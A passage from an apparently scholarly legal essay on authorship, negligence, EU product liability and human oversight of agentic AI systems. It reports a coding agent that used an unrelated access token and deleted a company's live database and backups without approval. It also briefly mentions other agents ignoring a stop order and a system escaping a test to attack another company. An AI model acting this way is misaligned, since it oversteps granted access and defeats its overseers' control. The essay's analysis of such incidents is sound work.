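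The article cites cases involving less advanced systems to show that attribution is already failing, but these cases suggest a different problem. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The article describes an inextricable blend of human and technical failure, yet federal investigators did separate the failures. They found that the safety driver had not been watching the road, that the software had not classified the pedestrian correctly and that Uber's risk assessment was inadequate. Prosecutors then charged the driver and not the company, which may have been unfair, but the causes were known. In another case, Houston teachers lost their jobs over scores they could not check because the algorithm was secret, a problem that disclosure would have largely solved.

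An untraceable origin also doesn't determine to whom a legislature should assign rights or liability. In copyright, functional equivalence gives all the rights to the person who directed the work, while in tort it may place much of the liability on the developer. A company could own the drug design that its system helped to produce, and the system's developer could share the cost of any injuries the drug causes. There are good reasons for this, such as the developer's power to make the system safer, but they would apply equally if every contribution were traceable.

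### What a log can settle

Mukherjee and Chang argue that even a well-kept log of every prompt, tool call, result and edit is not enough to tell human and machine contributions apart. Logs capture the system's inputs and outputs but not how it absorbs feedback internally, they say, and even a perfect log could not show where an idea originated. How far they are right depends on what the court wants to know.

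| Question about the report | What a complete log provides |
|---|---|
| Who wrote this sentence? | The answer, if it includes every draft |
| Did the user's earlier comments lead to this chapter? | A way to test it, by running the system again without them |
| Who first had the idea? | Who wrote it down first, but not what the user thought and left unsaid |
| How much of the report is due to each? | Material for an estimate, which depends on the method |

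Copyright protects wording, not ideas, so a record of who wrote each sentence gives a court much of what it needs. The objection is stronger for patents, where the idea itself matters.

A standard product adapts to its user mainly through stored text, which weakens the point about internal absorption. An investigator can read that text, delete it and run the request again. Suppose someone runs the constitutional scholar's request 100 times with the stored history and 100 times without it, and foreign cases appear in 80 of the reports with the history and 20 of those without. If the history never discourages such cases, about 60 of the 80 reports contain them because of it. The chance that the history made the difference in the disputed report is then 60/80, or 75%, which exceeds the "more likely than not" standard that civil courts generally apply. The test requires the same version of the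 model and similar search results, and it is much harder if the developer has since retrained the model on users' feedback.

The article's conclusion concedes some of this. It suggests combining large collections of logs with statistical methods, to give courts the kind of estimate that they already accept for antitrust damages. One method it names is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they might join. With a user U and a system S, and v for the value that each produces alone or together, the user's share is

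½ [v(U) + v(U and S) − v(S)]

Suppose the finished report is worth 100, the manager alone would have produced something worth 20, and the system, given only the topic, would have produced something worth 60. The manager's share is then ½ (20 + 100 − 60) = 30, and the system's is 70. If neither could have produced anything alone, the formula gives each of them half, whatever they did. That may be a fair way to divide money, but it doesn't show that half the report is human work. When a result needs both contributions, there may be no fact about how much is due to each, just as there is no fact about how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

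"Unmappability" therefore covers two different difficulties. The first is that there is an answer to whether the user's comments made a difference, but the evidence needed to find it is missing. The second is that how much each side contributed may have no answer apart from the method used to measure it.

### How courts treat people who work together

Courts rarely have to measure such shares when all the contributors are human. Joint authors in the United States own a work equally unless they agree otherwise. In *Ethicon v. U.S. Surgical* (1998), the court held that a man who had contributed to two claims of a patent co-owned all of it. After an accident, a jury can assign percentages of responsibility by considering how each party behaved and how that behaviour relates to the harm, and it is not expected to measure anything.

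Copyright law asks whether each person did enough to qualify as an author. In *Childress v. Taylor* (1991), the actress Clarice Taylor had proposed a play about the comedian "Moms" Mabley and supplied research for it, and Alice Childress had written it. The court held that Childress was the sole author. A manager who orders a market report from an AI system is in much the same position as Taylor. The system does the work Childress did but, unlike her, cannot own anything.

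The difficulty of separating human and machine contributions causes less trouble than the rule that no one owns the machine's part. When two people write a text together, a court doesn't need to know who wrote which line, because both can own the result. But the authorship of each line matters if one contributor is software, because competitors may copy the lines that no human wrote.

A legislature could remove that difference, as functional equivalence would. The United Kingdom did something similar in 1988, when it gave the copyright in computer-generated works to the person who makes the arrangements necessary to create them. A legislature could instead presume that material of uncertain origin is machine-made and free to use, which is how Mukherjee and Chang describe the present American default. That presumption would disadvantage a manager who wrote more than the records show, but courts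 could administer it just as easily. The choice between the two depends on whether people need the incentive of an exclusive right to produce such work, so the claim that only functional equivalence can stabilise the law is too strong.

### Tools that cannot collaborate

In *Do We Collaborate with What We Design?*, Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson reject the idea that people and AI systems work together. According to Mukherjee and Chang's summary, they argue that collaboration requires shared intentions, moral agency and the ability to help set the goals. AI systems, on this view, lack all three and are "heteronomous" tools, governed by something outside themselves.

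The reply is that a system asked for a climate report might by itself shift the focus from the cost of cutting emissions to the ethics of adapting to a warmer world. The user set the broad task, but the system changed the specific objectives. This shows that software can revise its intermediate goals, but not that it shares an intention with anyone. The shift could still come entirely from its training, its instructions and the articles it found. Evans, Robbins and Bryson have the better case on the meaning of "collaboration".

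However, calling the system a tool does not settle who owns its output. That label rules out the software as the owner, but the user may not have done enough to qualify either. The USPTO calls AI a tool and still requires a person to have conceived the invention. A camera is also a tool, but if a passing animal sets it off, its owner is not obviously the author of the photograph.

### Tracing fault through the software

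Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, take another approach to responsibility. The article might look like an answer to the unmappability thesis, since it claims that courts can trace culpability through a system's observable features. In fact it is a sequel by the same two authors, who present it as working out a "doctrinally conservative path" that the earlier article had mentioned. Courts would keep asking about fault and would use three features of the system as evidence about the people behind it:

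| Feature of the system | Evidence of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Intent | A developer rewards a model in training for getting round copyright protection |
| Predictive processing | Foresight | The system's own logs flagged the risk before the harm |
| Safety architecture | Care, or the lack of it | The safeguards were easy to bypass and better ones were feasible |

A diagram called an Operational Agency Graph then connects the people, companies and systems involved, with each connection weighed on this evidence. In one of the article's examples, a user asks for a report on market trends, and the system starts several sub-agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user asked for nothing unlawful, so the inquiry focuses on what the developer built the system to pursue and whether the developer limited what sub-agents could do. More generally, a user who tricks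 a system past sound safeguards would bear most of the blame. The developer would bear most of it if an innocent request caused harm because the safeguards were known to fail. If both were careless, they would share the blame.

The two articles are more compatible than they first appear, because the sequel divides responsibility among people and does not need to decide which part of a result was the machine's. But it also says that its framework does not address proof of factual causation. Causation is much of what the earlier article said had broken down, and a publisher whose material the sub-agents copied would still have to prove it. The sequel also weakens the earlier position, because there is less reason to abandon fault in tort if courts can still examine objectives, risk logs and safety filters, as the sequel maintains.

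The three kinds of evidence are not equally good. A logged warning about a particular action is strong evidence of what the developer's staff could have known. The article would also count "embedded knowledge", meaning what a model has absorbed from its training data, which is far too broad. A model trained on much of the internet has absorbed descriptions of almost every way of hurting someone, so its developer could never call any harm unforeseeable.

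Evidence about goals is most useful when someone has written the goal down. Nobody had done so for the attack on Hugging Face, and according to the sequel, novel behaviour of this kind may be hard to attribute to any specific design choice. A court could still assess whether the safeguards were reasonable without knowing how much of the plan came from the machine.

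## Fault, foreseeability and defective products

On Friday 24 April 2026, an agentic coding tool deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and vehicle records for car rental firms. The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Nobody intended this, so whether anyone has to pay for the loss depends on fault, meaning carelessness, or on rules that make a company pay even when it was not at fault.

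### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS's founder published a detailed account the following day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The tool was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the product that programmers use for testing, when it came across login details that didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. This required an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, which it found in a file unrelated to the job. In nine seconds, a single request deleted the live data and the backups stored with it. Railway's systems did not require confirmation.

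Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, and says PocketOS had no warning that the token could also delete data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, accepts part of the criticism. A customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but until that week a deletion requested by a program took effect immediately.

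The two accounts conflict over whether Railway's customers could limit what a token gave access to. Crane says they could not limit one to particular operations, environments or resources. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, down to one environment of one project, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Crane seems to be partly right, because none of the tokens Abdelwahab lists is limited to an operation such as managing web addresses, apart from a login method meant for outside apps.

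Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. By 27 April, Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

At least six parties could have prevented the loss or reduced it:

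| Party | Precaution open to it |
|---|---|
| PocketOS, the deployer | Keep the token where the tool could not read it, or choose a narrower one; keep a recent backup with another company |
| The person who set the task | Approve each command, or at least each deletion |
| Anysphere, which makes Cursor | Build the tool so that it cannot send a deletion request without approval |
| Anthropic, which developed the model | Train the model to stop and ask before an irreversible step |
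| Railway | Delay every deletion, explain what each token can do, store backups separately |
| The rental firms | Keep their own list of the weekend's bookings |

When Crane asked the tool to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken. It quoted an order never to guess, and wrote that it had guessed what the deletion would affect. It also quoted a rule against destructive "git" commands, which change the stored history of a program's code, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, that rule did not cover databases.

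*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the PocketOS case with a remark by the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, who said that when AI companies blamed a system for slipping out of control, the records later showed that it had followed its instructions. Nobody at PocketOS had instructed the tool to delete anything, but Brinsa points out that it stayed within the access it had been given. PocketOS did not know how much access that was, and a negligence claim would depend largely on whether the company should have known.

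### The claim in negligence

Suppose one of the rental firms lost €8,000 that Saturday. To win a negligence claim, it would have to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care, that the defendant breached that duty, and that the breach caused a loss of a foreseeable kind.

The claim against Railway, Anysphere or Anthropic could fail at the outset for lack of a duty of care. Common-law courts often refuse compensation in negligence for pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not follow from an injury or damage to property. They disagree about whether deleted data counts as property. The rental firm would probably do better to sue PocketOS for breach of contract. PocketOS could then try to recover the money from its suppliers, to the extent their terms of service allowed. A duty is easier to establish when the harm is physical. If an agentic system switched off the ventilation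 in a hospital ward, few courts would doubt that somebody owed the patients a duty.

A court decides whether there was a breach by comparing what the defendant did with what a reasonable company would have done. PocketOS could say that it had bought a leading model and written explicit safety rules, but that defence is weak if the tool could read a file containing a password that allowed it to delete everything. Railway could say that customers' automated scripts had always relied on requests taking effect immediately. But its website already delayed deletions, so Railway knew that people delete things by mistake and had a way to protect them. American courts generally do not accept a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, but the website's delay existed before the accident.

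Causation is easier to prove here than in many cases involving AI. Nobody has to explain why the model deleted instead of asking, because a narrower token would probably have made the request fail anyway. If more than one party caused the loss, a court can divide it between them. A deliberate act by another person sometimes breaks the chain of causation, and a defendant might argue that the tool's own decision did the same. But the tool is not a person, and in California AB 316 rules out the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

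It is harder to show that requiring human approval would have prevented the harm, because someone who had already approved forty harmless commands that day might well have approved this one too.

### An unlikely path to a likely accident

Nobody at PocketOS could have predicted a mismatched login, a search through unrelated files, a forgotten token and a mistaken guess about what would be deleted, but negligence law rarely requires anyone to foresee the exact sequence of events. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole and was badly burned in an explosion that nobody could have expected. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could play with them.

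Unattended software that can delete things raises the same point, and arithmetic makes it stronger. Suppose that each action by a coding tool has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a destructive error. That is a small risk for any one action. Over 5,000 actions, which might be twenty runs of 250 steps, the chance of at least one such error is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

or about 39%. Because errors cluster in particular tasks, some companies would face a much higher risk than others, but the average of half an error per 5,000 actions would stay the same.

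The developer can foresee more than any single customer. If 1,000 companies each use the tool for 5,000 actions, the developer should expect about 500 destructive errors, though it cannot tell which companies will suffer them. That expectation would not prove the knowledge that many crimes require, but negligence requires only that a reasonable developer would have guarded against the risk. There had been warnings by April 2026. Replit's tool had deleted a live database in 2025, and Crane adds that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a "critical bug" after the tool carried on despite a user's order to run nothing.

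Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes it. Any accident is foreseeable if it is described only as "something going wrong", but becomes unforeseeable once the description includes every detail. "Loss of data caused by a tool that can delete data" seems a fair description of what happened at PocketOS. The break-in at Hugging Face is more debatable. A judge could describe it as an escape from a test, which OpenAI had reason to expect after the earlier alerts, or as an attack on an unconnected company in search of answers, which was much harder to imagine.

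### How much care is enough

Even a foreseeable accident does not prove negligence, because some precautions cost more than they are worth. The American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while nobody was on board. A defendant is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

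B < P × L

Suppose a destructive error costs €50,000 in total. Over 5,000 actions, P × L is then 0.39 × €50,000, or about €19,500. Suppose also that a person whose time costs €100 an hour needs six minutes to check an action properly, and that 50 of the actions are deletions.

| Precaution | Cost over 5,000 actions | Less than €19,500? |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the token with a narrower one | €100 | Yes |
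| Have a person check every deletion | €500 | Yes |
| Keep a separate daily backup | €1,000 | Yes |
| Have a person check every action | €50,000 | No |

On these figures, a reasonable company need not review everything its system does, but it does need to restrict the token. The €100 cost of a new token should be weighed against the risk from all 5,000 actions it protects. A defendant who compared it with the €5 expected loss from a single action could wrongly conclude that the new token was a waste of money.

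Each precaution also affects the value of the others. If a narrower token reduces the chance of a destructive error to one in a million per action, the remaining expected loss is about €250, and checking each deletion costs more than it saves. But L must include other people's losses as well as the deployer's. If the rental firms' losses bring the total to €500,000, the remaining expected loss is about €2,500, and the checks are worthwhile again.

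Real cases seldom include such numbers, and judges and juries seldom do the calculation. The developer is usually the only party that can see error rates across many customers, so a claimant may need the developer's records to prove P. Still, the formula helps identify omissions that are hard to excuse. For example, Railway had already built the 48-hour delay for its website, and extending it to requests from programs would have protected all its customers.

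In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agentic systems pose to third parties. Negligence law requires only reasonable care, so a company that takes every worthwhile precaution pays nothing when an accident happens anyway, and the victim bears the loss. That seems tolerable when such accidents are rare and most people create similar risks for one another, but it is harder to defend when a few companies profit from millions of automated actions and the people harmed by errors had no say in those actions.

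### Employees, contractors and dogs

If a PocketOS employee had carelessly deleted the database, a victim would not have needed to show that the company itself was careless. Under vicarious liability, an employer is legally responsible for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Traditionally, a worker counts as an employee if the employer has the right to control how the work is done as well as its result. Companies are generally not liable in this way for independent contractors, who decide how to do the job.

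This test fits agentic systems badly. PocketOS could write rules for the tool, read its logs and stop it at any moment, which is more control than most employers have. But the tool chose its own steps, which is what distinguishes a contractor from an employee. A court that took the comparison seriously might release deployers from liability when their software acts most independently, much as Chesterman fears agency law would. Control over how the work was done was also divided, because Anthropic had trained the model, Anysphere had written standing instructions and PocketOS had added its own.

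Vicarious liability also requires a wrong by the employee, and software owes nobody a duty of care. A court could solve this problem by asking whether a careful programmer would have sent the same request, in keeping with Ayres and Balkin's view that replacing a worker with software should not lower the standard. This case would be easy, because the deletion was a misguided way of doing the assigned job, and employers are ordinarily liable for such mistakes.

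The law of animals deals with creatures that move by themselves and that their owners cannot direct step by step. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) reports that Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center use it as a model for AI. Medieval English law distinguished between ordinary dogs, dangerous dogs, foxes and wolves, and the Harvard group likewise sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and by whether anyone can be held accountable for them. In their scheme, New York City's chatbot, which told employers that they could take a cut of workers' tips, is an ordinary dog, and the city is accountable for it. A system that drives a car is a dangerous dog, which needs closer regulation. An open model that thousands of people have copied and altered is a fox, and a high-risk system that no one controls is a wolf.

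The comparison is useful because the owner of a dangerous dog can be liable without having controlled the bite. But a dog usually has one owner, whereas three companies shaped what the tool at PocketOS did, and the comparison does not determine which of them should pay.

### The European Union's new product liability law

EU law gives a clearer answer for some kinds of harm. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, as a 1985 law did, but expressly includes software. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. According to its preamble, software is covered whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if people develop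 or supply it outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for its defects.

None of this would help PocketOS or the rental firms. Only human beings can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of data they do not use professionally. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), companies that sell agentic systems under their own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. The law therefore does not cover losses from a system that buys the wrong shares or overpays for lamp housings.

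A private user is in a much better position. Suppose someone asks a household assistant to remove duplicate photographs from a laptop, and it deletes fifteen years of family pictures. The owner could claim the cost of recovering them, but may have no loss to claim for if they can be restored for free from a copy elsewhere.

The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so the claimant does not have to show that the developer was careless or could have predicted how the assistant would go wrong. Among other things, a court must consider how the product may be affected by its ability to keep learning after sale. If the assistant began deleting files without asking because of notes it had stored about the user, the developer could not defend itself simply by showing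 that the assistant was safe when sold. A manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates, and during that time it cannot escape liability by showing that a software fault appeared only later.

The law also makes defects easier to prove. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the log of the run, and to present it in a form that people can understand. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It presumes a defect in any of these situations:

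- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

Deleting originals in response to a request about duplicates looks like an obvious malfunction. If so, the court would presume a defect, and would also presume causation if the damage is typical of that defect. Even without an obvious malfunction, the court must presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

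Manufacturers are not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not on whether anyone could have foreseen the particular accident. Tests can reveal an AI system's tendency to delete things without asking, so the defence will often fail. The manufacturer owes the victim just as much if a third party contributed to the harm, for example by hiding a malicious instruction in an email. Terms of service cannot exclude the liability.

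Liability is more complicated when the assistant connects to outside services. The manufacturer is liable for a defective component that it supplied or agreed to, and the component's maker can be liable too. According to the preamble, making it technically possible to connect a service does not by itself count as agreement. If the user linked the assistant to an obscure photo service that then lost the files, the assistant's developer would not be liable for the defect in that service. The developer might still be liable if the assistant worked badly with a service that customers were likely to connect.

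Some users may be manufacturers without realising it. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, advises small Austrian businesses that using software internally does not make them manufacturers. That is right for a tax adviser who drafts letters with a bought chatbot, but the Directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, which probably covers a lamp maker that assembles its own agentic system. This hardly matters if the system only buys components, but if it also runs a machine that injures a visitor, the lamp maker could be strictly liable.

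### Which countries are ready

The member states must write these rules into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, on 8 October, as Januschewsky reports, and it was published on 27 October. In Austria, consultation on a ministry's draft ended on 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not put a bill before parliament.

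Delay matters because a private person generally cannot rely on a directive against a company until national law implements it. Judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, and a victim may be able to claim against the state for the delay, but neither is as good as a clear right to sue the developer.

The national laws will also differ somewhat, although the EU meant them to be nearly uniform. Reed Smith notes that Finland will not allow the defence based on the state of scientific knowledge, while Germany keeps it. The Finnish and Swedish drafts seem to make it easier for claimants to rely on technical complexity.

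Claimants whose losses the law leaves out, including PocketOS's customers, still depend on contracts and national fault rules. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but later withdrew it. Amid renewed calls for legislation, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Parliament is split, with one Green member arguing, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

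### How American law differs

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and it is less settled for software. The American Law Institute's 1998 summary defines a product mainly as tangible personal property, and courts have disagreed about whether software qualifies. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm that helped New Jersey's judges decide whom to release before trial was not a product. A year later, in *Lemmon v. Snap*, another appeals court let parents pursue a claim that Snap had negligently designed a feature displaying a user's speed, after three young men died in a high-speed car crash.

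American courts also distinguish manufacturing defects from design defects. If a product departs from its intended design, such as a cracked bottle, the maker is liable however careful it was. If the design itself is at fault, many states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which reintroduces much of Hand's comparison of costs and benefits. A household assistant that deletes photographs usually matches its developer's design, so the owner would probably have to argue that the design was defective. An expert might propose an alternative that moves files to a recycle bin for a month.

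American claimants have one advantage, since courts there have long required parties to hand over extensive evidence before trial. The EU's disclosure rules will make more difference in countries such as Belgium, where courts currently have narrower powers to order disclosure. The rental firms would face much the same difficulty in the United States, because American product liability usually does not cover purely economic loss either.

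### A responsibility gap or the wrong person blamed?

In 2004, Matthias argued that machines that learn while they operate create a "responsibility gap". He reasoned that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they can control, and that nobody has enough control over such a machine because neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. He concluded that society must either give up these machines or accept that some of the harm they do will be no one's responsibility.

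The argument is stronger as a point about moral blame for a particular act than as a prediction about law. Nobody at PocketOS, Anysphere or Railway is to blame in the way that someone who deleted the database on purpose would be. But several of them could have made the deletion impossible or reversible without predicting it, and negligence law can hold them liable for failing to do so. Where every party has taken reasonable care, Matthias is right that nobody is at fault, but a legislature can decide who pays, as the EU has done for the family photographs.

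"Moral crumple zone" is Elish's term for the opposite error, in which the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although a light on their control panel had suggested that a stuck-open valve was closed.

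Something similar began to happen to Crane. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article asked why anyone would give an AI tool permission to delete a volume, although PocketOS had not known it had given that permission. Blaming PocketOS is partly fair, since it chose where to keep its passwords and backups. Elish's warning applies more strongly to an employee who approves hundreds of commands a day and misses a harmful one. A legal duty to keep a person watching could make this worse if it gave companies someone to blame without giving that person a real chance to intervene.

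Maarten Herbosch, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, thinks tort law needs only targeted refinements. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, he rejects "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive, and finds distinctive problems only with complex systems and with those that benefit third parties. He compares the difficulty of proving causation to that in medical malpractice cases, where courts already decide whether a patient would have recovered with proper treatment. The comparison suits agentic systems, because an expert can estimate how often a system would have caused the harm if the developer had taken a given precaution.

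Herbosch would also treat flawed or substandard training data as a manufacturing defect. In the United States, some claimants would then not have to argue that a safer design was available. Suppose a coding model had learned from thousands of examples in which programmers dealt with failed logins by deleting the storage and starting again. Its developer would be strictly liable for the resulting deletions, however carefully it had collected the examples. But a manufacturing defect normally affects the occasional item that differs from the rest, whereas flawed data affects every copy of the model. The developer also selected the data, which makes the flaw look more like a bad design. A claimant would still have to prove that the examples caused the deletion, which may be harder than proposing a safer design when the model was trained on much of the internet.

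The PocketOS case supports Herbosch's general view more than this particular reform. No one has traced the deletion to flawed data, and a claimant would not need to. The token had excessive permissions, the backups were stored with the original data, and the deletion took effect at once. A court could assess these ordinary failings without any new theory of AI. The old rule against compensating pure economic loss is the main barrier to the rental firms recovering their losses from Railway or Anysphere, and it would apply equally if a human programmer had typed the command.

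## Human control over long runs and chains of agents

PocketOS could give its coding tool orders and could switch it off, but neither power was any use during the nine seconds in which the tool deleted the database. "Control" can mean at least four things, and a company may have some of them without the others:

- The right to give instructions. The *Restatement* requires a principal to have this right over a legal agent, and courts look for it when they decide whether a worker is an employee.
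- The power to stop the system or withdraw its access.
- The ability to understand what the system is doing while there is still time to act.
- Actual attention, meaning that somebody is looking.

When the purchasing system pays its deposit at three in the morning, the lamp maker has only the first two. Even a manager awake and watching might see only a log entry recording that the system had accepted the seller's standard terms, without the clause against cancellation. Blaming the manager for not stopping the order is fair only if the manager could have understood it in time.

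Jenkins and colleagues similarly argue that effective human oversight requires the power to intervene, access to the relevant information, authority to act, and procedures for reporting and correcting problems. For example, a clerk who notices and understands a mistake in an order but needs a director's signature to cancel it lacks the power to intervene. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, add time to these requirements.

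### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act comes close to requiring all of this for high-risk systems. Suppose the lamp maker uses an agentic system to screen job applicants. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

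- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign the task to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a person to confirm each result before anyone acts on it, except under a special rule on identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features.

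Attention is the hardest of these things to secure by design. A provider can build a clear screen and warn about automation bias, but that won't make a recruiter read the three-hundredth rejection carefully. Reversal also has limits, because an applicant rejected by mistake may have taken another job. A safe halt can also be hard to define. Stopping a purchasing system after it has cancelled the old supplier but before it has ordered from the new one could leave the lamp maker with no housings.

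The EU has postponed these duties, and they probably do not cover the purchasing system anyway, so the lamp maker has to choose its own form of oversight.

### Four ways to supervise a run

| Arrangement | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each act | An act that looks wrong in the request itself | Harm spread over several ordinary-looking acts; requests that people approve out of habit |
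| Monitoring with a power to intervene | A run that goes off course over minutes or hours | An act that takes effect in seconds; anything that happens while the person is away |
| Limits set in advance | Whatever someone foresaw and could define, such as a payment above €5,000 | Bad decisions within the limits |
| Review afterwards | Patterns that only show up across many acts | Harm that nobody can undo |

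The workload can make approval impractical, even where it looks like the safest choice. Suppose the lamp maker's system now handles orders, invoices and customers' emails, and takes 2,000 actions a day. Approving them at ten seconds each would take just over five and a half hours. Ten seconds is enough to read a name and an amount, but not a contract. If a proper check takes six minutes, checking all 2,000 actions would take 200 hours, which is a full day's work for 25 people.

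The company could instead require human approval only before the system spends money, deletes records or accepts a contract. Checking 40 such actions a day properly would take four hours. The other 1,960 actions would depend on limits and later review. But someone would have to decide in advance which actions need approval, and an email that seems ordinary can turn out to commit the company.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, recommends this kind of sorting and a maximum workload for each reviewer. If requests exceed that maximum, the company should slow the system down, pause less important work or add reviewers. The report also suggests that the company measure reviewers' attention by planting known errors among the requests and counting how many they catch.

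### How closely people watch

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is one of the larger studies of how people supervise agentic systems at work. It draws on a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build their own products, and on complete sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. To protect privacy, Anthropic had its model Claude classify the material instead of having staff read it.

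New users of Claude Code let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working to when it stops, and the median was about 45 seconds. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

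That is plausible, but an interruption does not necessarily prevent harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The study can't show how many harmful acts users missed. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it. Such pauses are useful because they can happen when nobody is watching, but the system has to recognise that it should ask, and the tool at PocketOS guessed instead.

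The API data cover a wider range of products in less depth. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of tool calls. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, so people were less involved in the work that is hardest to check. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, but at that rate a system that takes 2,000 actions a day would take 16 that nobody could undo.

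These figures have several weaknesses. Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the involvement figures as upper limits. Looking at tool calls one at a time cannot show how harmless steps combine into a harmful run. Nearly half the calls concerned software engineering, where people can test the result before using it. Anthropic also could not always tell a real action from a test, or see whether a customer reviewed the work later.

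According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the tool's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this rate alone does not prove carelessness. An experiment that Anthropic published in August comes closer to measuring attention. Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

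An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed. Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was making the automated check the default. The testers also had no code of their own to protect, but even if developers guarding their own databases caught three times as many such commands, they would still miss more than half.

These numbers support doubts that requiring approval would have prevented the loss in a case like PocketOS's. They also weaken a company's defence that an employee's click to approve an action proves careful supervision.

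People may judge plans more carefully than single commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than safety concerns. Still, a manager who reads one plan for the housings may notice more than a manager who clicks through two hundred requests, though this helps only if something stops the system from departing from the plan.

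### What is the person there to do?

Legislators often respond to a worrying algorithm by requiring a "human in the loop", someone who takes part in the decision. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn in *Humans in the Loop* that this can be a mistake, which they call the "MABA-MABA trap" after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers add a person to make up for a machine's weakness, expecting the strengths of both. They may instead get the weaknesses of both, such as a system that makes strange mistakes and a person too busy to notice them.

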